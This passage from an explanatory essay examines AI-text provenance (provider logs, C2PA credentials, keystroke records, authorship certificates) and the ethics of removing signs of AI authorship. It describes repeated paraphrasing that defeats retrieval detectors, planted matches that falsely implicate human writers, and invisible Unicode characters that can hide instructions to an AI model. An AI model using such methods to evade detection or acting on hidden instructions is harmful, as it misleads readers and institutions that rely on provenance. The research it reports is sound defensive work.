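If someone has edited the text, a negative result lowers the probability that ChatGPT wrote it only from 50% to 46%. A positive result is convincing in both rows, but only because ChatGPT was already a likely source. If a platform scanned all its users' posts and ChatGPT had written only one in a hundred, fewer than half of the marks it found would be genuine, even if nobody had edited the text. Edwards worries that platforms may come to treat the presence or absence of a mark as a sign that content is unlawful or untrue. She cites a British parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026 that found no major platform was yet filtering content by watermark.

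Even a genuine mark shows only that a company's model probably chose many of the words, not that anyone broke the law. Claude's translations carry a watermark although the Commission treats translation as exempt, and a newspaper may lawfully publish marked text without a label if an editor has reviewed it.

A mark can be missing because the text is short or was heavily edited, so its absence doesn't prove that a provider failed in its duty or that someone deliberately removed it. Edwards expects consumer authorities and copyright lawyers to treat the use of a removal tool as highly incriminating. They would have to find evidence of that use in someone's files or accounts, because a detector can't distinguish a text that has lost its watermark from one that never had it.

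## What else could show where a text came from?

A thorough rewrite can remove a watermark, but it doesn't change records kept outside the text. A chatbot's provider may have saved what the chatbot wrote, a publisher may have signed the article, and a student's word processor may have stored every draft. Matching these records to a rewritten text is difficult, and so is deciding who should be allowed to keep and search them.

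### Provider logs

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, the paper that introduced DIPPER, also proposes a defence against it. The provider saves everything its model writes. When someone submits a suspicious text, software searches the saved outputs for the closest match and flags the text if the two are similar enough. The person who submitted it learns only whether there was a match.

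One version of the search compares meanings, using embeddings like those in semantic watermarks. The other uses BM25, a standard search formula that gives rarer words more weight, to find the best match among the saved outputs. It then scores the overlap:

score = 2 × shared words / (words in the submitted text + words in the saved output)

If a 100-word paragraph shares 66 words with a saved output of 120 words, the score is (2 × 66)/(100 + 120), or 0.6. An exact copy scores 1.

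The table shows the share of AI texts that each method caught at a 1% false positive rate, after DIPPER had heavily paraphrased 300-token answers from three older models.

| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by shared words | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Search by meaning | 88% | 85% | 85% |
| Green-list watermark | 56% | 51% | Not tested |
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 33% | 22% | 38% |

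The search by shared words did best, so even this defence depends partly on the wording. DIPPER apparently kept enough of the original words for the search to find the source. A translation into another language would keep very few, so the provider would have to rely on the weaker search by meaning.

These searches covered only 3,000 saved outputs. A larger collection makes false matches more likely, because each added output is another that a human text might happen to resemble. The provider then has to require a closer match, and so misses more paraphrases. When Krishna and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1 million to 15 million outputs, detection fell from 98% to 97% for text modelled on old books, but from 90% to 80% for text modelled on Wikipedia. In their list of limitations, they call the loss small and cite only the result for books.

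A real log would be far larger. At 5 million queries a day, a rate the paper called conservative in 2023, a provider would save almost 2 billion outputs in a year. If detection of the Wikipedia-style text kept falling by the same amount with every tenfold increase, it would be about 63% for a log that size. This is a rough extrapolation, and better search software might detect much more. Short texts are hard to detect whatever the size of the log. With 2 million saved outputs, the search found less than a quarter of paraphrased passages of about 20 words, and it worked well only when passages had about 50 words or more.

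Repeated paraphrasing weakens retrieval further. Sadasivan and colleagues found that retrieval worked well after one round of DIPPER, but its accuracy fell to nearly 50% after five. They picked whichever of the five versions had the lowest detection score, which an attacker can do only with access to the scores. A provider can make this harder by returning only a yes or no and limiting the number of searches.

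It's also unclear how much of the original survived. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a failed match could mean the paraphraser changed the meaning or the software missed it. In a separate check on 20 watermarked passages, human raters judged that 70% of the repeated paraphrases preserved the content well, so probably both happened.

A match can also be misleading. If a student writes an essay and asks a chatbot to correct the commas, the provider saves a nearly identical copy, and a later search will find it. A model may also recite a text it has memorised, such as the Gettysburg Address. Krishna and colleagues suggest searching the training data as well to catch memorised text.

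Someone could also plant a match to make human writing look AI-generated. Sadasivan and colleagues report that they could easily fool the retrieval detector in this way and reduce its performance to 0%. For example, someone who wanted to discredit a journalist could ask a chatbot to rephrase her published article. The saved output's later date would clear her, but a detector that answers only yes or no would not reveal that date.

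Under the EU's Code of Practice, logging is optional and not sufficient on its own. Bontcheva and colleagues also restrict the log to the model's output and require providers to let users control what is logged and for how long. These two rules protect privacy but weaken the log as evidence. Because the log leaves out the user's request, an investigator can't tell whether the student supplied the essay or the chatbot wrote it. A user with something to hide can also refuse to have the output saved.

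Even a yes-or-no search reveals something about other people's conversations. Someone who guessed the wording of a confidential letter could test whether a chatbot had helped write it. Krishna and colleagues therefore propose limiting access to trusted users, such as teachers who agree not to misuse the search.

Each log covers only one provider, and a model that someone runs on their own computer leaves no log with any provider. A university that searched every provider's logs and found nothing still couldn't rule out that AI wrote the text.

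A company's log of its own output can be more definite than a statistical test for identifying text it generated. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) treats a provider's ledger of outputs, combined with an explicit rule for deciding which texts count, as the ground truth for attribution. That rule is easy to write for exact copies, but for text that has been paraphrased five times, someone has to decide how much resemblance is enough.

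The customer, instead of the provider, could hold the record. *AEX* (2026) describes a signed receipt that links a request to a hosted model with the complete output. A writer could use it to show exactly what the model contributed. The receipt doesn't prove that the output is true, that the provider added no hidden instructions, or that a particular model produced it. A writer who wants to conceal the model's help can keep the receipt private.

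### Signed metadata for text

A Content Credential also depends on somebody choosing to keep it. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the signed note includes a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. PDFs can carry a Credential, and so can Word documents and e-books, which are ZIP archives with room for it as an extra file.

A checking tool reports who signed the Credential, what the Credential records about the file, and whether the file has changed since signing. This shows that the provenance information is well-formed and has not been tampered with, but not that it is true (C2PA, 2025). According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, a positive result means that Claude may have made or processed the file, but it does not identify the content's author or the user.

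Credentials are more useful to people who want to prove where a text came from than to people looking for hidden AI use. A newspaper can sign its articles so that a reader can confirm that a PDF came from the newspaper and that nobody has altered a quotation. The signature gives no information about AI use unless the newspaper includes a statement about it. If someone copies the article into a new file and rewrites it, the new file has no Credential, like most files.

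C2PA offers a way to recover a lost Credential. The publisher keeps a copy in an online repository, and software finds the copy with a watermark or a fingerprint computed from the content. This method has the same problem with rewritten text as watermarks and provider logs do, because the software still has to recognise the text.

Plain text has no separate place for metadata, but in December 2025 C2PA added a method that hides a Credential among the characters. It uses variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between forms of the character before them, such as two styles of an emoji. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can turn a whole Credential into a string of invisible characters. These stay with the text when someone copies and pastes it.

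The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for this method, repeats C2PA's advice to use it only where no other way of embedding is feasible. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, C2PA has separate methods for web pages and for structured text such as source code, which store the Credential in the page's code or in comments.

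The people who maintain Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, have objected to the method. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, argue that it uses valid characters in a way the standard doesn't permit. They concede that it probably won't disrupt searching or displaying text. But Unicode's maintainers have already abandoned several other schemes for putting invisible information into plain text, and Constable and Hadley don't think this one is a good idea either.

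Security is the more serious objection, because invisible characters can also hide instructions to an AI model from the person reading the text. In March 2026, Freytag, Davis and Scherer proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software should show misplaced selectors as missing characters, which many programs draw as empty boxes. Those programs would then show a signed paragraph with a long row of boxes attached. The Unicode Consortium's technical committee has recommended a formal liaison with C2PA, so the two groups may still find a compromise.

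Even if they do, the invisible Credential won't survive rewriting. Someone who retypes the paragraph won't copy the hidden characters, and tools that delete them, such as Meyer's, would remove the Credential without changing the visible text. If the hidden characters remain but someone edits the visible text, the hash no longer matches. The reader then knows that the text has changed, but not who changed it or how.

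### Records of the writing process

Word processors such as Google Docs and Microsoft Word can save earlier versions of a document. Some tools for schools also record each keystroke and its time, so that a teacher can replay the writing. The student, the school or a software company may hold the record. The record shows how the words entered the document, for example whether they were typed over three evenings with many false starts or pasted all at once.

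A keystroke record can't show where the words were before someone typed them. A student can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it out. Copying often looks different from composing, because people who compose tend to pause between ideas and return to earlier sentences, while people who copy type more steadily. But some programs type out a finished text automatically, with pauses and corrections. If schools come to rely on keystroke records, these programs will have the same appeal that humanizers have now.

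Honest students can also produce suspicious records. Some write by hand first, dictate, or draft in another program. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 students submit essays, and AI wrote 200 of them. If half of the AI essays and a tenth of the other 800 arrive in a single paste, honest students wrote 80 of the 180 pasted essays. A teacher who treated every paste as cheating would be wrong about 44% of those essays.

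A detailed record of the writing process is better for clearing someone of suspicion. Weeks of notes, abandoned paragraphs and changes of mind take effort to fake, and a student can show them to the panel if a detector flags their work. The organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track asked people who had submitted suspicious papers for such records.

Collecting such records from everyone is far more intrusive. A keystroke log preserves the sentences a writer deleted, the hours she worked and how long each paragraph took, which might reveal an illness or a disability. A reporter's early drafts may name a confidential source. If students keep their own version histories and show them only when questioned, the university sees much less. Even then, a student without a history may be suspected for that alone.

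### Certificates of human authorship

Writers can also declare that they wrote a text themselves. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" certification for books in 2025. Authors who state that a person wrote the text, with only minor use of AI such as spell-checking, may display the Guild's mark. Nobody watches them write, so the mark depends on their honesty.

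A digital signature can protect such a declaration from forgery. Software can verify that the holder of a particular key signed these exact words and that nobody has changed them since. It can't verify that the signer composed them, because a signed chatbot essay would pass the same check. A word processor could sign its keystroke record, which would stop a student from altering the record afterwards but not from typing out a chatbot's answer.

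The certificate is most credible when the signer has something to lose. A novelist who signs a false declaration risks her contract and her readers' trust, whereas someone with an anonymous account can create a new key and start again. Someone still has to discover the lie, perhaps through a saved chat or a witness. A missing certificate is very weak evidence that AI wrote a text while most human writers don't have one.

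### Rules that don't depend on origin

An institution can decide who is responsible for a text instead of trying to find out who wrote it. The AI Act partly does this by exempting text under editorial responsibility from its labelling requirement. Many scientific journals refuse to list a chatbot as an author because it can't take responsibility for a paper. The human authors are responsible for every error, whether or not they used AI.

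Rewriting does little to get around such a rule. An invented reference or false quotation is still a fault after a humanizer changes the style, and anyone can check for it without a detector. Using a humanizer may even make a writer more likely to break the rule, because humanizers often introduce such errors.

Edwards compares provenance data to the record of a car's registered keeper. The keeper may not have been driving at the time of an accident, but the record is still useful in law, as long as people don't rely on it too heavily. An editor's responsibility is firmer, because the editor has agreed in advance to answer for the article, whoever wrote it.

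But some readers care about origin for its own sake. A memoir without factual errors can still disappoint someone who believed the named author wrote it. A peer review can be accurate, bland and entirely machine-written, with no particular fault to punish. An editor could also put her name to 200 articles a day without reading them, so the rule needs penalties strong enough to deter careless approval.

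Universities can also assess the student in person. An oral examination or a supervised essay tests what the student can do without help. A student who submitted a chatbot's essay but understands the subject may pass the oral, which is a much bigger problem in a course meant to teach writing than in one meant to teach chemistry. The main drawback is time, since 15-minute interviews with 200 students take 50 hours. Interviews may also disadvantage anxious students and less fluent speakers, and a supervised essay can't replace a month of research.

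### An essay, an article and an anonymous post

Evidence of where a text came from can be useful or almost worthless, depending on who controls the record and whether anyone can ask the writer questions.

| Evidence | Student essay | News article | Anonymous post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider log | May match the essay, but also honest work that a chatbot corrected | Can't show whether an editor reviewed the text | Too short in many cases, and the provider may be unknown |
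| Signed metadata | Easy for the student to leave out | Confirms the publisher and any later changes | Could link posts by one author, at some risk to anonymity |
| Writing record | Useful for answering an accusation | Useful inside the newsroom, but may expose sources | Rarely available |
| Human-authorship certificate | Adds little to an ordinary honesty declaration | Backed by the publisher's reputation | Has little behind it |
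| Responsibility or assessment in person | An oral or supervised test | A named editor who corrects errors | Nobody to question |

For an essay that counts towards a degree, a short conversation with the student about her draft probably gives better evidence than any log. She can explain why she dropped an argument or chose a source, and the university doesn't have to monitor everyone's typing. In large courses, this may be practical only for a sample of students or for disputed cases.

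A news publisher already has a reputation to protect and a legal duty not to defame people. It can sign its articles, keep its drafts private and correct mistakes publicly. If readers also want to know whether AI wrote an article, the publisher has to tell them, because neither the signature nor the editor's name shows this.

Anonymous posts are the hardest case. A service could confirm that a real person controls the account without publishing a name, but that person might still post a chatbot's words. Requiring real names would identify someone to hold responsible, but it would harm whistleblowers and others with good reasons to hide. A platform can instead judge a post by what it does, such as making a false claim or repeating a message that hundreds of other accounts have posted, without determining who or what wrote it.

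## When is removing signs of AI authorship legitimate, and when does it deceive?

An institution can write rules that ignore where a text came from, but many readers still care who wrote it. A writer who removes the signs of AI from a text can deceive them even if every sentence is true. Whether the edit is deceptive or harmless depends on what readers come to believe about who wrote the text, whether they rely on that belief, and whether the writer owed them the truth.

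### What counts as deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* says that deceiving is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deception doesn't require a statement. People can deceive by staying silent, by saying something true that implies something false, or by wearing a wedding ring when they aren't married. Someone can also tell the truth in a fake accent, which misleads listeners about the speaker but not about what was said. Restyling a chatbot's text to sound human can similarly mislead readers about who wrote it, even if everything in the text is true.

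Many philosophers hold that deception must be intentional. Suppose a town's press officer writes a release about the library with AI's help, then cuts the hopeful last sentence because it tells residents nothing. On this view, if a resident then assumes that she wrote the release alone, she has at most misled him. She deceives him if she cuts the sentence to make him believe that.

Deception isn't always wrong, as when friends plan a surprise party. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that a falsehood wrongs only a person who has a right to the truth. Readers of a text usually have that right because of a rule that they and the writer both accept, or because of an assurance the writer gives. The philosopher Thomas Carson similarly describes lying as inviting people to rely on what one says and then betraying their trust.

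Curiosity alone doesn't give readers a right to know something. They might like to know a novelist's religion, but she doesn't owe them an answer. That changes if she hides her religion to get money from readers who she knows would refuse to buy the book if they knew.

### One edit in different settings

Suppose a chatbot writes two paragraphs on how vaccines work, then rewords them to remove signs of AI authorship. A nurse checks the facts and prints the paragraphs in a clinic leaflet. Her patients rely on the information being correct and on the clinic standing behind it, and they are right to do so. A nursing student hands in the same paragraphs for a grade. The teacher assumes that the student can explain vaccines, which may be false.

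A disclosure rule can also change what readers can infer when a text doesn't mention AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) proposes that researchers may use AI to rephrase sentences for clarity without saying so, but must disclose it if AI writes a whole introduction. It calls undisclosed drafting "the new ghost authorship". Readers of a journal with that rule can take a missing declaration to mean that the researchers wrote the text, whereas on a website without any rule they can infer almost nothing from it. Even a clear policy depends on honesty, though. Researchers interviewed for *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) were unsure which uses they had to declare, and often saw disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody could verify it.

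The stakes matter too. Sahebi and Montefiore (2026), in *People are using AI to communicate without disclosing it*, compare two cases. In the first, a worker lets a colleague admire meeting notes that ChatGPT tidied, which gives the colleague a slightly wrong idea of the worker's neatness. In the second, a woman delivers an AI-written eulogy for her oldest friend, whose children may treasure words that they believe came from her grief.

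Public opinion only partly follows these distinctions. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 Americans one imagined situation each and asked whether the writer needed to disclose AI use. People were more likely to say yes if the writer couldn't have produced the text alone or had copied the AI's words almost unchanged. How hard the writer had worked made no clear difference.

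When the writer let the AI take the lead, people who imagined themselves as the writer had about 80% lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than people who imagined themselves as the reader. The estimated gap almost disappeared when the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it.

Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between texts meant to evaluate the writer, to teach and to entertain, but purpose may still matter. Each participant saw only one situation, so nobody compared a cover letter with a blog post, and the results are compatible with purpose doubling the odds. Every situation also stated that no rule forbade AI, which removed one of the main reasons a student's essay differs from a story.

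### Good reasons to remove the signs

The simplest legitimate reason to remove signs of AI authorship is that many of them are bad writing. A writer who deletes an empty use of "testament" or a formulaic ending improves the text for readers, who have no right to clumsy prose as a warning that AI wrote it. She may know that the edit also makes the text look more human, but she makes it to improve the writing.

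Protection from false accusations is at least as strong a reason to remove signs of AI authorship. A student who wrote her own essay and changes a phrase because a detector flagged it isn't deceiving her teacher, because she is trying to convince the teacher of something true, that she wrote it herself. Her position is less clear if AI is forbidden and she runs the essay through a humanizer, because she has then used AI.

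Some people who wrote most of a text themselves object that a watermark can't distinguish AI editing from AI authorship. Gizmodo's *People Are Rushing to Find Ways to Remove Claude's AI Text Watermark* predicts that this will create a "false binary", in which readers who learn of a watermark assume that AI wrote everything. Some fiction writers fear for their reputations. Someone who writes an essay, has Claude translate it and then removes the watermark prevents that mistake, but may lead readers to think that no AI was involved. A note such as "translated with Claude" would avoid both errors.

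Edwards has little sympathy for removal on these grounds. Because Anthropic has been open about what its mark means, she blames society's assumptions for any unfair conclusions. She advises anyone whose reputation couldn't survive a Claude watermark not to use Claude for any part of the work. That advice is reasonable for a professional novelist with other ways to edit, but much harder on a second-language writer who can't afford a translator.

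Privacy justifies some removals better than others. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says that its watermark carries no identifying information and can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat. Removing it therefore does little to protect a user's identity. It does hide the use of AI, which can also be private, for example if someone relies on a chatbot because of dyslexia. A Content Credential can contain more detail, so a writer has more reason to remove one before sharing a file with strangers.

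Ghostwriting is the most common precedent for putting one's name to someone else's words. USC Dornsife traces the English term to 1908, and Fortune (2026) describes a public discomfort with the practice that is about as old. Few people feel cheated when a president reads a speechwriter's lines, because they know presidents use speechwriters. Carson makes a similar exception for two hardened negotiators who misstate their final price, since neither expects the truth and so neither breaks the other's trust. In many laboratories, a senior author likewise guides a paper and vouches for it without writing any of it.

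Such a custom protects a writer only if her readers know about it. Most people don't expect a ghostwriter behind a friend's eulogy, and nobody yet knows which kinds of AI writing the public will come to expect. Disclosing the use of AI doesn't solve every problem either. In 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University used ChatGPT to write a message of support to students after a shooting at another university. A note at the end disclosed this, so the office deceived nobody, but one student still saw a "sick and twisted irony" in it. The students were offended that nobody had taken the trouble to reflect on the tragedy.

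### The penalty for honest disclosure

People who admit to using AI often lose trust, which gives even honest writers a reason to hide it. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) measured this loss in 13 experiments. Participants judged people such as professors, job applicants, analysts and artists, some of whom disclosed that they had used AI. Over 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

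Disclosing AI use reduced trust even when people said they had used it only for proofreading, or that a person had reviewed its work. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Readers who liked technology and thought AI accurate lost less trust, but they still lost some. Trust fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

Schilke and Reimann returned to the question in a smaller study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They showed 94 people a letter in which a managing director dismissed a warehouse worker. Half also saw a disclosure that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and they trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less than the others did. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the disclosure would trust him less than one who didn't about 63% of the time. Another experiment with the same design gave similar results.

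An independent team, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, found a more uneven penalty in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026). They showed 547 people an email or social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work, and told them how JT had written it. The table gives their average trust in JT on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants were told | Work email | Social media post |
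|---|---|---|
| JT wrote it alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT wrote it with help from AI | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI wrote it alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

Trust fell sharply when AI had written the text alone. Help from AI reduced trust in JT's social media post, but the small difference for the email could easily be due to chance. Participants rated disclosure as important, at 5.4 out of 7. On average, they said that learning of AI help wouldn't make them see a text more negatively, but their lower trust in JT's post suggests that it would.

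In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine learning experts rated research summaries higher for trust and quality when they knew a language model had been involved. Many favoured disclosure on principle. When they didn't know who had written a summary, they looked for robotic phrases and words like "delve" instead of judging the science. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) also found that not every disclosure in news writing reduces trust.

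The penalty gives writers a motive to hide AI use, but whether it excuses them depends on why readers distrust it. Schilke and Reimann's participants thought the director who used ChatGPT was behaving less typically and was less committed to his job and less authentic. Distrusting a method merely because it is unusual is close to prejudice, and that distrust should fade as AI becomes ordinary. But a dismissed worker has good reason to care whether his employer put any effort into the letter, and a director who hides his use of ChatGPT to seem conscientious keeps that information from the worker.

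Writers can also keep more of their readers' trust by not disclosing that they used AI. In the experiment in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, readers of professional-quality public health messages didn't suspect AI unless told, though finding out later substantially damaged their trust. Suppose a writer would lose 16% of her readers' trust by disclosing and 30% by being exposed. If she cares only about trust, she does better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure is below 16/30, or about 53%. Removing the signs of AI lowers that chance. Schilke and Reimann therefore want any compulsory disclosure rule to be strictly enforced, because otherwise the loss of trust falls entirely on the people who obey it.

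### Documented deceptive uses

In coursework, the false belief about who wrote the work is itself the harm. Fang and colleagues cite research in which students changed the tone and style of AI text before using it in their assignments. Teachers use essays to find out what students can do, so an essay the student didn't write defeats that purpose even if it is excellent. Submitting one also cheats classmates who did the work and, later, employers who trust the degree. A paid human ghostwriter would do the same damage, but a chatbot is far cheaper and always available.

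Peer review is similar when AI supplies the judgment. A paper's authors and the editor who decides on it rely on a qualified person having read it. The 506 reviewers ICML caught had promised not to use AI at all. A reviewer who breaks such a promise only to fix her grammar still deceives the organisers about her compliance, but the authors lose nothing.

Hidden AI use in research papers often comes with a more serious fault. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Lead to Academic Misconduct at University of Hong Kong* (2025) collects news reports about a published paper that cited works AI had invented. A doctoral student faced disciplinary action, and a professor stepped down as associate dean. The false citations misled other researchers. Disclosing the use of AI wouldn't have made the citations real, but it might have prompted someone to check them. *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing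 as a Form of Research Misconduct* argues that undeclared use deserves "no second chance", particularly if nobody has verified the content.

*Academ-AI* (Glynn, 2024) collects papers with suspected undeclared AI text, mostly found through typical chatbot phrases left in by their authors. The collection can include only authors who didn't remove the signs, so it can't show how common undeclared AI use is, or whether more careful authors also invent fewer citations.

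In one case from journalism, AI helped cause the harm. The author Alex Preston used an AI tool to draft a book review that The New York Times published in January 2026. According to Singapore Law Watch's *High profile gaffes surrounding AI use offer cautionary tale*, the review contained phrases and descriptions from an earlier review in The Guardian. A reader noticed, and the Times stopped working with him. The earlier reviewer would have had the same complaint if Preston had copied the phrases by hand, but the Times also objected to his reliance on AI, which broke its editorial standards.

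Publishing articles under invented journalists' names deceives readers, whether a human or an AI wrote the text. In 2023 the news site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated's website had published product reviews under the names of people who didn't exist, with AI-generated portraits. The company that supplied the reviews said that humans had written them. Even if that was true, readers had trusted the experience of reviewers who didn't exist. Fake customer reviews also deceive shoppers, and they harm honest sellers. A 2024 US Federal Trade Commission rule bans reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, and it covers both human and AI writing.

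AI mostly makes fraud less work. OpenAI has closed the accounts of romance and investment scammers who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. Their victims lose money because they believe in a false lover or a false investment, and scammers can tell those lies without AI. But clumsy language used to be a warning sign, and with AI one scammer can write fluently to hundreds of people in languages he doesn't speak.

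Influence operations also depend on large numbers of messages. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had stopped five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models to write comments and articles. Hiding AI authorship may not make any single message much more persuasive. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in which messages labelled as AI-generated still persuaded people. The more damaging deception is making a hundred posts seem to come from a hundred independent citizens, which requires varying their style so that they don't all sound like one chatbot.

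### Four harder cases

Readers may enjoy a novel and still object when they learn that AI wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) found that people rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped with it, and attempts to reduce the effect failed. *The authenticity penalty* (2026) reports that this research included 16 experiments with more than 27,000 participants. Although the text is the same either way, readers are entitled to choose for reasons other than its quality, just as a vegetarian who liked a soup can still complain that the cook hid the beef stock.

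A novelist deceives readers if AI wrote much of her novel and she restyles it so that readers who don't want AI-written fiction will buy it. Using AI to check spelling or suggest a title is different, since few readers would assume from her name on the cover that she did without such help. Publishers also rely on the belief that the named author wrote the book. *StoryScope* (2026) reports that Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 after it was flagged as about 78% AI-generated.

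Other novelists may suffer a different harm, which is lost revenue. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 14,419 self-published novels, none of which disclosed whether they contained AI text. In 20% of the books, which made 12% of the sales, the detector attributed more than a quarter of the text to AI. Even among books with no detected AI text, early revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. One author reportedly published more than 200 romances under 21 names in a year. The study can't prove that AI caused the fall in revenue. If it did, the harm came from the number of new books, and labelling AI text would help only if enough readers then avoided the labelled books.

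Whether hiding AI help in a job application is deceptive depends on what the employer is testing. An engineer who uses a chatbot to improve the English in her cover letter doesn't mislead the employer about her engineering. If the job consists of writing letters to English-speaking customers, the same help hides a weakness that the employer needs to know about. A useful check is whether she could do at work what the letter suggests she can do, with the tools she would have there. Sahebi and colleagues cite an experiment in which applicants who used AI seemed less competent and less likely to be hired, so she has a real reason not to mention it, but she would be lying if the form asked whether she used AI and she said no.

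A personal letter may express real feelings in words someone else wrote. Greeting cards have long done this without deceiving anyone, because the recipient can see that the sender bought the verse. A man who asks a chatbot to write his wife an apology in his own style removes that clue. If he told the chatbot what he regretted and recognises himself in the result, her main belief, that he is sorry, is true. If he asked only for "something that will make her forgive me", that belief may be false. Sahebi and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to forgive a sender whose apology involved AI. A man who suspects his wife would feel this way has reason to tell her he used AI, or to write the letter himself.

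A dissident has no duty to help the police find her. She may remove metadata and marks from a pamphlet and have a chatbot rewrite it in a bland style, since her own phrasing could identify her. Text that sounds like a chatbot may be safer for her than text that sounds like a particular person. Her readers need her claims about the government to be true, and she still wrongs them if she invents a massacre or pretends to speak for a movement that doesn't exist. If a foreign intelligence agency published the same text with the same marks removed and claimed to be a local dissident, it would deceive readers whether or not AI wrote the text.

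### Does every removal damage a shared signal?

Removing a watermark may make watermarks less useful to everyone, even if the removal deceives nobody directly. Suppose there are 500 human texts and 500 AI texts, and 400 of the AI texts carry a detectable watermark. The chance that AI wrote an unmarked text is then 100 in 600, or 16.7%. If people remove half of the watermarks for harmless reasons, 300 of the 800 unmarked texts are by AI, and the chance rises to 37.5%. Each removal makes little difference by itself, since the first one raises the chance only from 16.7% to 16.8%.

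This also harms human writers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research showing that readers distrust AI writing when they believe some texts come from AI but can't tell which. The same paper examined 863 critical Amazon reviews and found suspicion of AI in every category of book, including gardening. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing, an accusation that a human author can't easily disprove.

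The usual defence of removing a mark of AI authorship is that writers don't owe the public one. European law requires providers to add the mark, and a writer who never agreed to carry it doesn't break a promise by removing it. A duty to keep marks would also fall mostly on honest people, since those who mean to deceive would remove them anyway. This defence is convincing for tells, the habits of style that suggest a chatbot wrote the text, because nobody designed them as a public signal. It would be absurd to ask people to keep writing badly so that others can recognise a chatbot.

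The case for removal is weaker for watermarks, which providers add for the public's benefit and which don't harm the prose. People often have some duty to support a shared system that works, if doing so burdens them little. At present a watermark may make readers trust a writer less, can't show how little AI contributed, and helps almost nobody outside a few approved institutions. Her duty to keep it is therefore slight when she has a good reason to remove it. That duty would grow if watermarks could distinguish AI editing from AI authorship, if ordinary readers could check them, and if writers were penalized less for honest disclosure. Even now, someone who publishes a removal tool for thousands of strangers can't claim that its effect is too small to matter.

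## Should an AI model help a user remove these signs?

A general chatbot has far more users than any tool built to remove the signs of AI authorship, so its answers to removal requests can affect far more texts. The companies behind the chatbots forbid several kinds of deception about authorship, but their usage rules cover few of the requests people make. A model also usually has to respond without knowing what the user will do with the result.

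### What the providers' rules cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids people to "submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". That covers coursework and articles for magazines that ban AI. The policy also bans fake reviews, bots that claim to be human, and mass messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin. It doesn't mention watermarks, Content Credentials or detectors.

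The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. An earlier policy banned "academic dishonesty" by name, as well as impersonating a human by presenting results as human-generated. The current rules on misleading audiences about a text's origin mostly concern impersonation, fake personas and networks of supposedly independent websites. In August, The Next Web took the policy to forbid someone from removing a watermark and publishing the text under her own name. That is less clear under the current rules.

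OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban academic dishonesty, deceit, spam and impersonation, and don't mention marks or detectors either. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "represent that Output was human-generated when it was not", although they give users ownership of the output. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK have separate terms. OpenAI watermarks text automatically only in the EU, so the clause on human-generated output probably doesn't apply to most people who have a ChatGPT watermark to remove.

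Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans claiming that a human alone created AI content "in order to deceive", but allows exceptions for educational and artistic work, among others. Google's terms of service, as excerpted by ConductAtlas, also ban fake reviews and misleading others into thinking that a human created AI content.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
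| Coursework | No AI-assisted work without permission or attribution | No academic dishonesty | Not in the usage policy |
| Passing AI text off as human | No fake personas, no bots posing as people | No claim that output was human-generated (outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK) | No claim of purely human authorship in order to deceive |
| Fake reviews | Banned by name | Covered by the ban on deceit and spam | Banned by name |
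| Evading detectors or removing marks | Not in the usage policy | Not in the usage policy | Not in the usage policy |

All three companies' terms forbid bypassing their "protective measures", and Edwards thinks Anthropic's clause could cover a watermark removal tool. But a user could reasonably doubt that the clause applies, because a protective measure usually protects the service, while a watermark helps other people identify where text came from after it has left the service.

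The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to forbid tampering with metadata marks, and Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the signatories. These companies should therefore have an explicit ban somewhere. A usage policy that omits the ban isn't a breach, because they may put it in their terms or technical documentation instead, where few users will read it.

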